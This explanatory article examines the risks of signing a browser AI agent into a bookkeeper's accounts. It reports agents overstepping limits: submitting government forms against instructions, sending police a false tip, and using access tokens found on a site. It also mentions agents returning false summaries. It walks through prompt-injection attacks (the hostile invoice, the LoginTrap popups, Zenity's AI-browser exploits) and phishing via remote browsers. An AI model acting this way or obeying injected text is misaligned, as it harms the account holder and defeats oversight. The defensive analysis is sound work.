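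CloudCruise can supply a phone number or inbox to replace the one on the account. If the bookkeeper accepts, the codes go to the agent's service first, and the bookkeeper receives them only if a forwarding rule is set up.

An agent in the bookkeeper's session might be able to open the account settings and register its own passkey, unless the site asks for a fresh factor first. W3C allows ordinary software on a general-purpose computer to hold passkeys, and in its registration example the user may already be signed in. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (Sakimura, 2025) argues that NIST's rules have a gap because they let someone add a strong factor from a session that began with a weak one, so an attacker with a stolen password could add a passkey. An agent, or other software that controls its browser, could do the same.

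Such a passkey could outlast the 30-day session and would make the sign-in look stronger than it is. According to W3C, a passkey response proves that the user was present and consented, and the device is responsible for obtaining that consent. If the device is a program on the agent's machine that accepts a click as consent, the agent can consent in the user's place. A physical button on a security key is harder to fake because the agent can't press it without extra hardware.

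### Convenience against proof that a person was there

With any of these arrangements, the accounting site receives a valid password and code, or a valid signature, as it would from the bookkeeper. If someone later disputes a payment, no one can tell from the login record whether a person was there. NIST's guidelines say that their protections address theft and are not intended to stop people from deliberately sharing their secrets, and that few technical controls can detect such sharing.

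Adding the seed is convenient for tasks that run overnight. CloudCruise warns that a task that depends on a person may stop until morning if a session expires. Browser Use suggests that people automating their own accounts start with a saved login and add the seed only if the site often signs them out.

Giving away the seed would save the bookkeeper little time. A 30-day session needs about one code a month. Even if the site followed NIST's 24-hour limit for level 2, the bookkeeper would enter about 22 codes in a month of working days, which might take ten or fifteen minutes. Keeping a person involved in signing in to an account that holds a firm's finances is worth that effort. Giving away the seed makes more sense for a separate account with few permissions, where the firm already expects software to sign in alone.

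Revoking access is also harder after giving away a factor. Signing out ends a session but doesn't change the seed. The bookkeeper would have to replace the authenticator on the account, delete any forwarding rule and remove any passkey they don't recognise.

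## False sign-in requests and leaked control links

A sign-in request can be false in three separate ways, and the bookkeeper might meet any of them:

- The agent is on a fake site. It searched for the accounting site, say, and followed an advertisement to a copy at a similar address. The request does come from the agent, but the password goes to a criminal.
- The site is real, but the task doesn't need a login. While looking up a supplier in an online directory, the agent meets a popup that urges visitors to sign in, and it asks the bookkeeper to do so. Nobody steals a password, but the agent's machine now has a session it had no use for.
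- The machine belongs to an attacker. The bookkeeper receives a message that looks like the agent's usual request, opens the link and signs in to the real accounting site, in a browser that someone else runs.

Checking the site's address can expose a fake site, but it doesn't protect against an unnecessary login or a login on an attacker's machine, because the address is correct in both cases.

### How a web page makes a login look necessary

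*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a web page can convince an agent that it has to log in. The researchers copied 80 pages from real travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service websites and added a popup to each copy. The popup had a message presenting login as required to continue, a fake login button and a close button. The agents had 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on the page.

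The attacker in this study controls the page and the login form behind the button, but doesn't know the user's task, the model or the agent software. The statement therefore has to suit the page. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce it:

1. The model summarises the page and makes up a harmless test task that doesn't mention logging in.
2. It writes several statements, each with a different reason to log in.
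3. Two evaluator models predict what an agent would do on the page. One of them has an extra reminder to avoid suspicious instructions.
4. If both predict a click on the login button, the program keeps the statement. Otherwise it rewrites the failed statements and tries again.

The button led to a login page with a description written to fit the original site. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent typed private information from its instructions into the form.

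| What they varied | Clicked the false login button | Entered private information |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, all in the Browser Use agent | 93% on average | 86% on average |
| Three agent programs, all using GPT-4o | 84% to 94% | 68% to 89%, 79% on average |

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Once they reached the form, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 filled it in most consistently. The other two more often left it incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that are good at finishing tasks are more vulnerable here because they treat the login as another step to complete.

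Changing the agent software didn't solve the problem either. Besides Browser Use, the study covered the academic system LiteWebAgent and Skyvern, which has a separate component that checks its progress. Guo and colleagues think Skyvern's design may even help it complete the false form once it has accepted the login as part of the task.

They also tried each page nine times, repeating three tasks three times each. With Browser Use, every page succeeded at least once against every model. A few pages never succeeded against Skyvern or LiteWebAgent.

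Guo and colleagues then tested defences in the task instructions, in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and in a layer that supervises the agent's actions. The defences reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

The 86% figure doesn't apply to handover, because these agents already had the private information. An agent that has never received the password can't type it into a fake form. The 93% figure is more relevant, since a click on the login button is roughly the point where a handover product would stop and ask the person. The study didn't include human users, so it didn't measure how many would have refused.

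Rates in a current product may also differ for other reasons. The pages ran on a local test server, so the agents had no realistic web address to judge. Each run ended after five steps, which left little time to notice a mistake. The models are now several versions old. But even a much lower rate would matter, because an attacker can put up as many pages as they like.

An agent could make the same mistake without any attacker. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found login pages on about 359,000 of a million popular sites, and many legitimate sites repeatedly prompt visitors to sign in. In the study, clicking the close button was usually the sensible response.

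### When the browser belongs to an attacker

A person can also type a password into the right site on the wrong computer. Brown, Astranova and colleagues (2025), in *BitM Up! Session Stealing in Seconds Using the Browser-in-the-Middle Technique*, describe an attack that works this way. They work for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In general terms, the attack goes like this:

1. The victim opens a link from a phone call, text message or email.
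2. The link displays a live view of a browser on the attacker's machine, open at the real site's login page.
3. The victim signs in, including the second factor. The real site accepts the login and gives the session to the attacker's browser.
4. The attacker disconnects the victim and keeps the session.

Brown and colleagues compare phishing through a remote browser to having the victim sit down at the attacker's computer and sign in there. Older phishing tools pass the real site's pages through a fake address, and the attacker has to adapt the tool to each site. With a remote browser, the attacker can target almost any site in seconds.

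Mandiant built its own version for testing clients' defences and has not released it, because criminals could use it. The tool can save browser profiles, let an operator watch a session live and record it. Companies that rent out browsers for agents sell much the same features.

| | Genuine takeover | Browser-in-the-middle attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The person, by giving the agent a task | The attacker, with a call or message |
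| Where the browser runs | On a machine the person or their company chose | On a machine the attacker controls |
| What the person sees | A live view of the real login page | The same |
| What the person types | Password and second factor | The same |
| Address in the person's own browser | The agent or browser provider's | The attacker's |
| Who may be able to watch | The provider, and anyone else with the link | The attacker |
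| Where the session stays | On the agent's machine | On the attacker's machine |
| What the person has agreed to | Use of the account for a task | Nothing beyond their own sign-in |
| What happens next | The agent continues and the person can stop it | The attacker uses the account |

A genuine handover and a false sign-in request use nearly the same technical arrangement. They differ in who controls the machine and what the person agreed to, but the accounting site can't easily tell them apart. The similarity makes handover a slightly awkward habit to teach, because a bookkeeper who does it every week gets used to opening a link and typing a password into a picture of a website, at an address that isn't the website's.

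Brown and colleagues recommend security keys or client certificates, which are digital credentials typically tied to one device. The attacker's browser has neither, so the login fails. They warn that this protection works only if the person's own device is free of malware.

Most passkeys and security keys also fail in a legitimate remote handover, so a failed passkey could mean an attack or an ordinary handover. If it is an attack and the bookkeeper enters a code instead, the attacker gets a code that works.

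### The fake AI advertising tools of October 2026

According to The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026), the security company Island found a group of phishing websites that offered advertising tools under the names of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Manus and Meta's agent Muse. Victims probably arrived through fake invitation emails. Each site had a "Connect" button, supposedly for linking an advertising account.

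The button opened what looked like a new browser window but was only a drawing inside the web page. Its address bar showed a trusted address such as accounts.google.com. This trick is called browser-in-the-browser. Unlike in the similarly named browser-in-the-middle attack, the login page itself is fake.

The genuine address was visible only at the top of the victim's real browser, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*. The drawing also changed to match the victim's device. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTやClaudeを装う偽広告サイト、Googleアカウントを狙うフィッシング攻撃* (2026), a Japanese report on the same findings, mentions copies of Safari's address bar and dark mode.

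A criminal watched each login live and tried the password on the real account. They could then choose what to show the victim, such as a number-matching prompt or a request for a text-message code or phone approval. They could also reject a code and ask for another.

The criminals also kept up with the news. The fake site museads.ai appeared on 16 September, eight days after Meta launched Muse. Island saw hundreds of submissions, and TechRadar reported that the campaign was still running. There may be fewer victims than submissions, because the platform saved every password attempt and could prompt the same person several times.

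Advertising accounts are valuable to attackers because they have a stored payment method and an approved budget, and a manager's account may give access to several clients' accounts. According to Mynavi News, attackers can add their own administrators and restrict the owner's access, so recovery may take weeks or months.

These were fake AI products, and no real agent requested the logins. But the criminals asked people to sign in so that an AI tool could do their work, which is very close to a handover request. They could probably imitate a message from a paused agent with little extra effort.

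### What each check catches

| Check | Fake site | Unnecessary login | Attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site address in the agent's browser | Yes, if the person reads it carefully | No | No |
| Address at the top of the person's own browser | No | No | Yes, if they know the provider's address |
| OpenAI's review model and form preview | Sometimes | Probably not | No, if the request comes from outside ChatGPT |
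| Opening the product and the site without using a link | Yes | No | Yes |
| Password manager that matches addresses | Yes, if it runs in the agent's browser | No | Only if the person takes its silence seriously |

During a takeover, the person has two addresses to check. The address inside the live view identifies the website, and the address in their own browser identifies whoever provides the view. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can draw anything inside the view, including an address bar, so only the address in the person's own browser helps in that case.

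Some live views may not show the address of the site open inside them. Cloudflare offers a mode that shows the browser's interface and tabs, but it doesn't work with the handoff command. Browserless lets the developer turn on the browser's interface. A developer who expects people to type passwords should turn on the interface where possible, or display the site's address next to the view.

OpenAI does more of the checking itself, using a model that reviews both the request and where the information will go. By default, ChatGPT also needs the user's approval before it visits a new site in the cloud browser. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe. They can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against this.

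On its help page, OpenAI gives no detection rate for the review model and says its safeguards don't remove every risk. LoginTrap gives some reason for caution, because its program kept only statements that worked on an evaluator given a reminder about suspicious instructions. OpenAI's review model performs a different task and may do much better.

However, the real site of a supplier directory should pass a phishing check even if the agent has no reason to log in there. The preview doesn't show whether the login is necessary either, and a good copy of a login page will look fine in it. OpenAI describes the review for its sign-in form but doesn't mention one for the takeover link.

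A bookkeeper can avoid most false sign-in requests by not using links in messages. They can open the agent's product from a bookmark, find the paused task, and type the accounting site's address into the agent's browser themselves. This is harder with services that rely on sending a link. On Cloudflare, a developer can instead limit the browser to a list of allowed web addresses for the whole session. The list has to be correct in advance and include any separate login site.

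Password managers are good at detecting small differences in a website's address, but a manager in the bookkeeper's own browser has access only to the address of the live view. It will normally offer no password, whether the takeover is genuine or an attack. The bookkeeper then copies the password across by hand, which bypasses the address check.

ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't use the person's own browser extensions. Address matching works better when the agent runs in the person's own browser, as with 1Password's feature for Claude. Even there, address matching doesn't fully protect a password on a genuine page. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which malicious scripts and browser extensions read passwords after a password manager had filled them in.

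None of these checks detects an unnecessary login. Guo and colleagues argue that future defences should consider whether the user's task needs a login. For now, the user can judge this better. The bookkeeper knows before the task starts that it involves one account on one site, and can refuse a request for any other. Refusing such requests would also have stopped most of the logins in LoginTrap, regardless of the popup's wording.

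### Who can use a control link

Even when a sign-in request is genuine, a leaked control link can give the wrong person access. Hyperbrowser, which also rents out remote browsers, tells developers to treat these links as "sensitive secrets".

Before the login, someone with an interactive link can watch the page. They could also send the browser to a fake copy of the accounting site and wait for the bookkeeper to sign in there. During the login, they may see a one-time code on the screen. They can also tell the agent to continue. Browserless warns that anyone with the link can choose "Done", which is another reason for the script to check the page afterwards.

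After the login, they can use the account as the bookkeeper. Some links allow more. Cloudflare's default mode opens Chrome's developer tools, which can run code on the page and, according to Cloudflare's April 2026 documentation, display its network requests. Those requests normally carry the session cookie, which they could copy.

A handoff link doesn't open the developer tools, but the mode is set in the link's address, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether the server stops people from changing it. Developers should assume that a leaked link gives access to those tools too.

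Control links can leak through ordinary logging and chat. Cloudflare's example script prints the link to the program's output, which many companies store in logs. Browserless' *Advanced hybrid automation patterns* says that production logs must not contain such links. A link in a team's Slack channel is available to everyone in the channel.

With BrowserAct's *Remote Assist*, the agent runs a command and receives the link, so the link may end up in the model's input and the conversation history. BrowserAct advertises that a teammate can open the link and finish the step, but doesn't mention an expiry time or a sign-in for the person who opens it.

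Expiry times vary enormously:

| Service | How long the link works | What happens to an open view when the time is up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 5 minutes by default, from 1 minute to 1 hour | It stays open while the browser runs |
| Hyperbrowser | 12 hours, while the browser session is active | Not stated |
| Browserless | 30 seconds by default, and the developer can extend it | It closes |

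Suppose the bookkeeper's link reaches the wrong person at 9:00 a.m. With Cloudflare's default setting, they have until 9:05 to open it. With Hyperbrowser, they have 12 hours, until 9:00 p.m., if the browser is still running.

Someone who opens Cloudflare's link before it expires can stay connected during the login and afterwards. Browserless' timeout closes an open view, but until then anyone with the link can reopen the view after a viewer disconnects.

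A single-use link stops a second person from opening it later. CloudCruise's link for watching an agent's browser becomes invalid once it is opened, and the developer has to request a new one. If a stranger opens the link first, it won't work for the bookkeeper, which is at least a warning. But email scanners and chat programs sometimes open links automatically, and could use up the link before the bookkeeper opens it.

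Requiring the viewer to sign in is stronger, because a leaked address is then useless by itself. Cloudflare lets people open live browsers from its account dashboard. This suits the developer but not the bookkeeper, because the dashboard lists every active browser in the account. Upstash, another provider, offers links that only let people watch, and puts its interactive view in the customer's console.

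A developer can also put the live view inside a product that has its own login. This keeps outsiders away from the page, but the control link is still in the page's code. Anyone who copies the link may be able to use it without logging in.

View-only links don't work for the sign-in, because the person has to type. They are useful for supervising the agent afterwards, although the viewer can still read the firm's accounts. Where the service enforces the restriction also matters. Browserless blocks input on its server, and Cloudflare blocks typing, navigation and code for that connection.

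Browserbase's read-only example relies on a style setting in the surrounding web page, which doesn't apply if someone opens the link directly. Kernel, a similar service, uses a "readOnly" setting in the link's address. Before sharing the link, developers should test whether removing that setting restores control.

Browserless also has a command that closes a link early. In its example, the script monitors the page and closes the link as soon as it detects a successful login. The bookkeeper and anyone else using the link then lose the view.

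## What the agent can do in the account after sign-in

After the bookkeeper signs in and returns control, the agent can use nearly everything in the accounting site that the bookkeeper can, because the site has no separate permissions for the agent. It can read invoices, export the customer list and edit supplier records. If the bookkeeper's role allows payments, the agent can usually make those too.

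Hiding the password from the model is still worthwhile, because without the password the agent can't start a new session after this one ends, try the same password on other sites or get past a page that asks for it again. But ordinary work in the account doesn't require the password, so the agent can do that work once a person has signed in.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, published the day after OpenAI launched its sign-in form, also distinguishes between the password and the session. It accepts OpenAI's account of how the form protects the password but says the problem is the session, which stays on a computer the user cannot see.

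Inside the session, the program that carries out the model's requests can block an action, or the model can refrain from requesting it. Relying on the model is the weaker safeguard, because it reads text written by other people, which can influence the actions it requests.

### A hostile invoice

Suppose the bookkeeper has asked the agent to match 120 invoices against payments. One of them comes from a fraudster and looks like a regular supplier's. A note at the bottom states that the supplier has changed banks, and that the firm must update the supplier's record before it can match the invoice. The note is a prompt injection, and it could work like this:

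1. The agent opens the invoice to read its number and amount. The note enters the model's input with everything else on the page.
2. The model has to work out which text is information and which is an instruction it should follow. The bookkeeper's request and the fraudster's note both reach it as text, and the note sounds like part of the job.
3. If the model accepts the note, it opens the supplier's record and requests a change to the bank account number.
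4. The agent's program types the new number and clicks "Save". The browser attaches the session cookie.
5. The site finds the bookkeeper's account, confirms that the bookkeeper may edit suppliers and saves the change.
6. At the next payment run, the firm pays the fraudster.

The login worked as intended, and nobody stole a password or a cookie. Fraudsters already try the same trick on people. An experienced bookkeeper would phone the supplier on a known number before changing anything, but the agent won't make that check unless someone builds it in.

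The model may well ignore the note, since developers train their models to do so, and many such attacks fail. But the fraudster can send the same invoice to a thousand firms at almost no cost and needs only a few agents to accept it.

### Why browser rules that separate websites don't stop an agent

Browsers enforce the *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. If the bookkeeper has a supplier's website open in one tab and the accounts in another, code on the supplier's page can't read the accounts.

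Sites also defend against *cross-site request forgery*, in which one website makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's cookie attached. A common defence is to put a secret value in each genuine form and reject any request that lacks it.

Neither protection stops an agent from reading text on one site and then acting on another. The agent opens the accounting site in the normal way, not through a script on the supplier's page, and fills in the genuine form, which contains the secret value. To the browser and the site, this looks like a person reading something in one tab and typing in another.

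*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for several other browser protections. For example, filters that remove malicious scripts from comments don't remove ordinary sentences, and an ordinary sentence is enough to instruct an agent.

*PleaseFix*, a conference talk on AI browsers (Bargury, 2026), calls this a design choice by the companies that make them and says that their main defence is the model's safety training. That understates the confirmations and site permissions that some products have. However, none of these is as dependable as the same-origin policy they stand in for, which a browser applies every time, whereas a trained model refuses most of the time.

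The same-origin policy doesn't protect the supplier's bank details from the fraudulent invoice, because both are in the same account and the attack doesn't have to cross from one site to another.

### What researchers showed in 2025

Shapira and colleagues tested four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, OpenOperator and a browser extension called Do Browser. The researchers built a website about European cities, posted comments on it, as any visitor could, and gave the agents harmless tasks such as summarising the page.

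The comments imitated helpful notices rather than telling the agents to ignore their instructions. One example was a notice that the page was out of date and a better version was available elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues call this *task-aligned* injection, because following the comment seems to help with the user's task. The note on the bookkeeper's invoice works the same way.

They demonstrated attacks from a list of nine types. Three depend on a signed-in session or a stored login: taking private data, capturing login details and acting as the user. In one demonstration, Do Browser used a test Twitter account to post a confession to stealing money. Four others need no special access, including one that makes the agent return a false summary. The agent could, for example, tell the bookkeeper that every invoice matched when several did not.

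Shapira and colleagues report attack success rates of 80% to 100%, based on 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. They tested Browser Use with now-old models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and sometimes had to reword the harder attacks first. The figures are weak evidence about current products, and they don't apply to Operator, which was harder to mislead.

Operator usually asked before it submitted a comment, but it was more likely to submit without asking when the user had said they were going for coffee and told it to handle the task "end-to-end". So "Match these invoices and list any problems, but don't change supplier records" is a better request from the bookkeeper than "sort out this month's invoices".

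*ChatGPT Operator*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a separate set of demonstrations that focused on private data behind a login. The attack text was in an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can report problems. It led Operator to an account settings page on another site where the user was signed in. Operator copied the user's private email address and typed it into the attacker's page.

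Operator normally asked for confirmation before clicking a button to submit a form, so the attacker's page had no such button. The page transmitted text as soon as Operator typed it, and typing hardly ever triggered a confirmation. The demonstration also worked with Booking.com and The Guardian. Attempts to change account information were much less successful because most triggered a confirmation, although one early attempt to change a GitHub status succeeded.

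The researcher reported the problem to OpenAI, and the attack stopped working about two weeks later. The weakness in Operator's confirmations still matters because a product that asks for confirmation only before the final click can miss data sent earlier.

### Attacks on AI browsers in August 2026

An AI browser is an ordinary browser with an agent built in or added as an extension. In August 2026 the security company Zenity presented attacks on five of them at Black Hat, a security conference. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes what happened after the agent read hostile content during a routine task:

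| AI browser | Where the hostile content was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A post on social media | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp and, in a second attack, ordered goods from Amazon for the attacker |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Read files on the computer and took over the user's 1Password vault |
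| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browser history | Deleted working servers in the user's AWS account |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browser history | Leaked the user's browsing history |

Much of the damage was possible because all five agents work in the person's own browser, or in one where the person has signed in to many sites. The user who asked Claude to summarise some emails had not asked it to use Slack, but Claude had access to Slack because the user was signed in to it in the same browser.

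According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Anthropic classed the Claude findings as "informative", and OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report. SecurityWeek described both sets of problems as still unpatched in August, more than six months after Zenity reported them. Perplexity blocked its agent's access to local files, but Zenity got around the block twice.

These demonstrations come from Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Its page gives no success rates, so users can't tell from it how often an attack would fail. *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, a summary by another security vendor, PointGuard AI, notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. But the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible with products people use, and that the consequences extend well past the page the user asked about.

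Notebookcheck points out that Zenity's tests did not include the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. If the bookkeeper signs in only to the accounting site in that browser, malicious instructions in an invoice can still cause the agent to misuse the accounts, but the agent has no email or Slack session to use. Each additional site the bookkeeper signs in to weakens this protection.

### Mistakes and actions nobody asked for

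An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. It might confuse two suppliers with similar names and mark the wrong invoice as paid. If the totals don't agree, it might complete the task by adding a false adjusting entry to make them agree.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several cases of unwanted behaviour and groups them into four kinds. In one kind, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the cases, across the four kinds, involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that it notified each agency.

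Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of the forms:

- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page.
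- While working on sample tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Anthropic, the model seemed to be making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic didn't name the agencies. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

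According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*, the instructions for the police task barred the model from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. A bookkeeper could easily leave a similar gap, because few people would think to write "do not create adjusting entries" before they had seen an agent create one.

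The second case is more worrying for anyone who relies on instructions, because the model was given a clear instruction and still misidentified the last click. A program that blocks the submit button doesn't depend on the model correctly predicting what comes next.

Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5 also used working access tokens it found in a settings file behind a local government's property map to query the map's server directly. The data was public but normally cost money. In a signed-in account, an agent might similarly find an API key, a secret that lets a program use the account, and use it to finish the task faster.

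The forms in Anthropic's report seem to have been open to the public. A form submitted by mistake in the bookkeeper's session would arrive under a real customer's name and probably look valid, so a spam filter would be less likely to catch it.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers a wider range of cases. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and counts 25 incidents with elements of both. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, but it is a good reason to check the accounts themselves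 and not only the agent's summary.

### How one session leads to other accounts

Email is the most dangerous account to leave signed in on an agent's machine, because password reset links and codes arrive there. In OpenAI's example of this risk for its withdrawn ChatGPT agent, a user asks the agent to plan a group dinner using their calendar and recent emails. While looking at restaurants, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site.

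Zenity later demonstrated something similar with Claude in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker starts a login or password reset on Slack or X, and the agent watches Gmail for the code and passes it to the attacker. The agent can reach the user's second factor because both are in the same browser.

In *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, an October 2026 interview in Tom's Guide, Rishi Bhargava of Descope puts email first among the things people should hesitate to hand over. Descope sells identity products, but his advice doesn't depend on using them. If the bookkeeper's accounting site sends password reset links to the bookkeeper's inbox, an agent with access to that inbox could probably use one to get back into the accounts after the session expires.

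Changes inside the account can outlast the session too. The agent could make them because of an injected instruction, or because it thinks they will help with the task. On a typical business site they might include:

| Change | What continues after sign-out | What someone has to undo |
|---|---|---|
| New API key | Software with the key can still use the account | Revoke the key |
| New user or administrator | That person can sign in with their own login | Remove the user |
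| New recovery email or phone number | Its owner may be able to reset the password | Restore the old details, then change the password |
| Email forwarding rule | Copies of new messages, including codes, go elsewhere | Delete the rule |
| Supplier's bank details | Future payments go to the new account | Correct the record and check recent payments |

In one of Zenity's attacks, Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, which stored the user's source code. The attacker could then get in through their own account, so signing Atlas out would not have ended that access.

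After anything suspicious, the bookkeeper should therefore end the session and check the account's users, keys and recovery settings. The bookkeeper should also check for a passkey that the agent might have registered for itself in the account settings.

### Limiting sites and supervising the agent

By default, ChatGPT asks the user before each new site, which would help against an attack like the one on Operator because the attacker's page would normally be a new site and the user could refuse it. If the user lets ChatGPT approve sites itself, it might approve a malicious page that looks harmless.

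Site permissions don't stop the fraudulent invoice, since the bookkeeper has already approved the accounting site. They also don't stop data from leaving through a site the user trusts. Zenity's attack on Claude, for example, shared the user's files through Google Drive, which was open for a legitimate reason. OpenAI states that permission to use a site is separate from approval of an important action there.

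A product can also require the user to watch the agent. Operator sometimes told the user to monitor what it typed and clicked. Embrace The Red saw this instruction on GitHub and Outlook but couldn't tell which pages triggered it. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas had a similar "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites and a logged-out mode in which the agent worked without the user's accounts. The logged-out mode is better for any task that doesn't need an account.

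Supervision lets a person stop an action that no rule covers. It also removes much of the reason to use an agent, because watching it make 120 matches might take a bookkeeper almost as much effort as making them. OpenAI's current help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention a watch mode, and instead promotes the fact that the task can continue after the user closes the computer.

A reasonable compromise is to watch the first few invoices and then any step that changes something other than a match. But even an attentive person can miss an attack. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the user's task appeared to finish normally.

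### Confirming important actions

ChatGPT is meant to ask for confirmation in the chat before taking an action that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a payment. This protects the bookkeeper only if ChatGPT identifies the action as important and the bookkeeper understands what they are approving.

Neither is certain in the invoice example. Editing a supplier's record isn't a payment, and until the next payment run, anyone can reverse it in a minute. A product that asks before payments might allow the edit without asking. The payment itself may come days later, when someone at the firm approves a batch of payments to familiar supplier names.

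If the product does ask for confirmation, the model that the fraudster has already misled may write the question. "Update the supplier's bank details as stated on their latest invoice?" would be accurate, and the bookkeeper might well approve it. A safer confirmation would show the old and new account numbers, copied from the page by ordinary software, and state that the instruction came from the invoice. Most of the cross-site warnings that Embrace The Red received from Operator were generic notices that a website might contain conflicting instructions, and didn't identify the suspicious text.

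Too many confirmations can lead people to approve changes without reading them. If the agent asks about each of 120 invoices and each answer takes ten seconds, the bookkeeper spends 20 minutes approving matches. They will probably stop reading after the first 50 and approve a changed bank account at number 87 without noticing it. Attackers exploit the same weakness, called *approval fatigue*, by sending repeated approval requests to a person's phone. It would be better to let the agent make reversible matches without asking, and have it ask only about changes to bank details, users and security settings.

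The product's restrictions must also cover other ways to get the same result. During Zenity's attack, Atlas couldn't click Amazon's final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and the purchase went through. Zenity says its attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

Shapira and colleagues propose having a second model check each proposed action against the user's task. It receives only the task and the action, not the web page, so hostile text on the page can't influence it directly. If the task is to match invoices against payments and the agent proposes changing a supplier's bank account, the second model should flag the mismatch. They don't report testing this, and it depends on the user's request being narrow. One of OpenAI's examples for the cloud browser is to reconcile invoices and also update records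 in the accounting software. A change to a supplier's bank account could appear to be part of that task.

### When the site asks for another factor

The accounting site can require a fresh second factor before a sensitive change, even in a session that is already open. The agent then can't save the new bank details unless it can obtain the code. This is stronger than a confirmation in the chat because the site enforces it regardless of what the model does.

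The check loses its value if the agent can supply the factor itself, so a firm that relies on the check should not give the agent access to the authenticator seed or the bookkeeper's inbox.

The agent may also ask the bookkeeper for the code, as it did at the first login. An app code isn't tied to a specific action, so the same one could sign the bookkeeper in or approve a new bank account. If the agent says only that the site requires another code, the bookkeeper may assume that the session has expired. They should open the live page and read what the code would approve.

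It is safer for the site to send the details to the person's phone, outside the agent's browser. EU payment rules require something like this for most online payments. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the approval works only for those details. A fraudster who controlled the agent's screen couldn't change what appeared in the bank's app. But the person would still have to notice an unfamiliar account number next to a familiar supplier's name.

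The site usually determines which actions require the user to authenticate again. Before signing an agent in, the bookkeeper can test this by starting to edit a supplier's bank details on their own computer. If they reach the final "Save" button without the site asking for a code, it may not ask the agent for one either.

### Whose name is in the log

The accounting site's log will probably list the bookkeeper as the person who changed the supplier's bank details at 7:42 p.m., because the agent made the change through the bookkeeper's account. The internet address may belong to a data centre, which suggests an agent, but it doesn't show whether the bookkeeper was in control at that moment.

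The agent's provider may have better records, but the firm can't count on getting them. The compliance logs that OpenAI offered business customers for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions on the virtual computer. The screenshots stayed in the user's conversation until the user deleted it, so a bookkeeper who deleted old chats could have removed the best evidence of what the agent did.

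It can take a long time to connect an action with an agent. In the Philadelphia case, Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached their Real-Time Crime Center, but they still objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew about the homicide.

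Shapira and colleagues suggest a standard signal that would identify an agent to a website. The site could then label the agent's actions in its log or apply extra checks. Agent developers, browser makers and websites would all have to adopt the signal, and it would help only if agents sent it reliably. Until then, the bookkeeper can save the agent's conversation and note the times of each handover, so the firm can compare them with the site's log.

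### Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it wouldn't protect the bookkeeper's firm. The firm would depend on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law.

Suppose the bookkeeper also uses an agent to pay household bills. Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, which it defines as transfers that someone else initiates without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days can lose at most $50.

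However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access. Under the official commentary on the rule, if a family member or co-worker goes beyond the authority the consumer gave them, the consumer is fully liable unless they had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers.

A bank could argue that an agent is like the co-worker, because the consumer signed it in and it did more than they wanted. The consumer could reply that the exception applies to a "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. The bank might then argue that the company running the agent is the "person".

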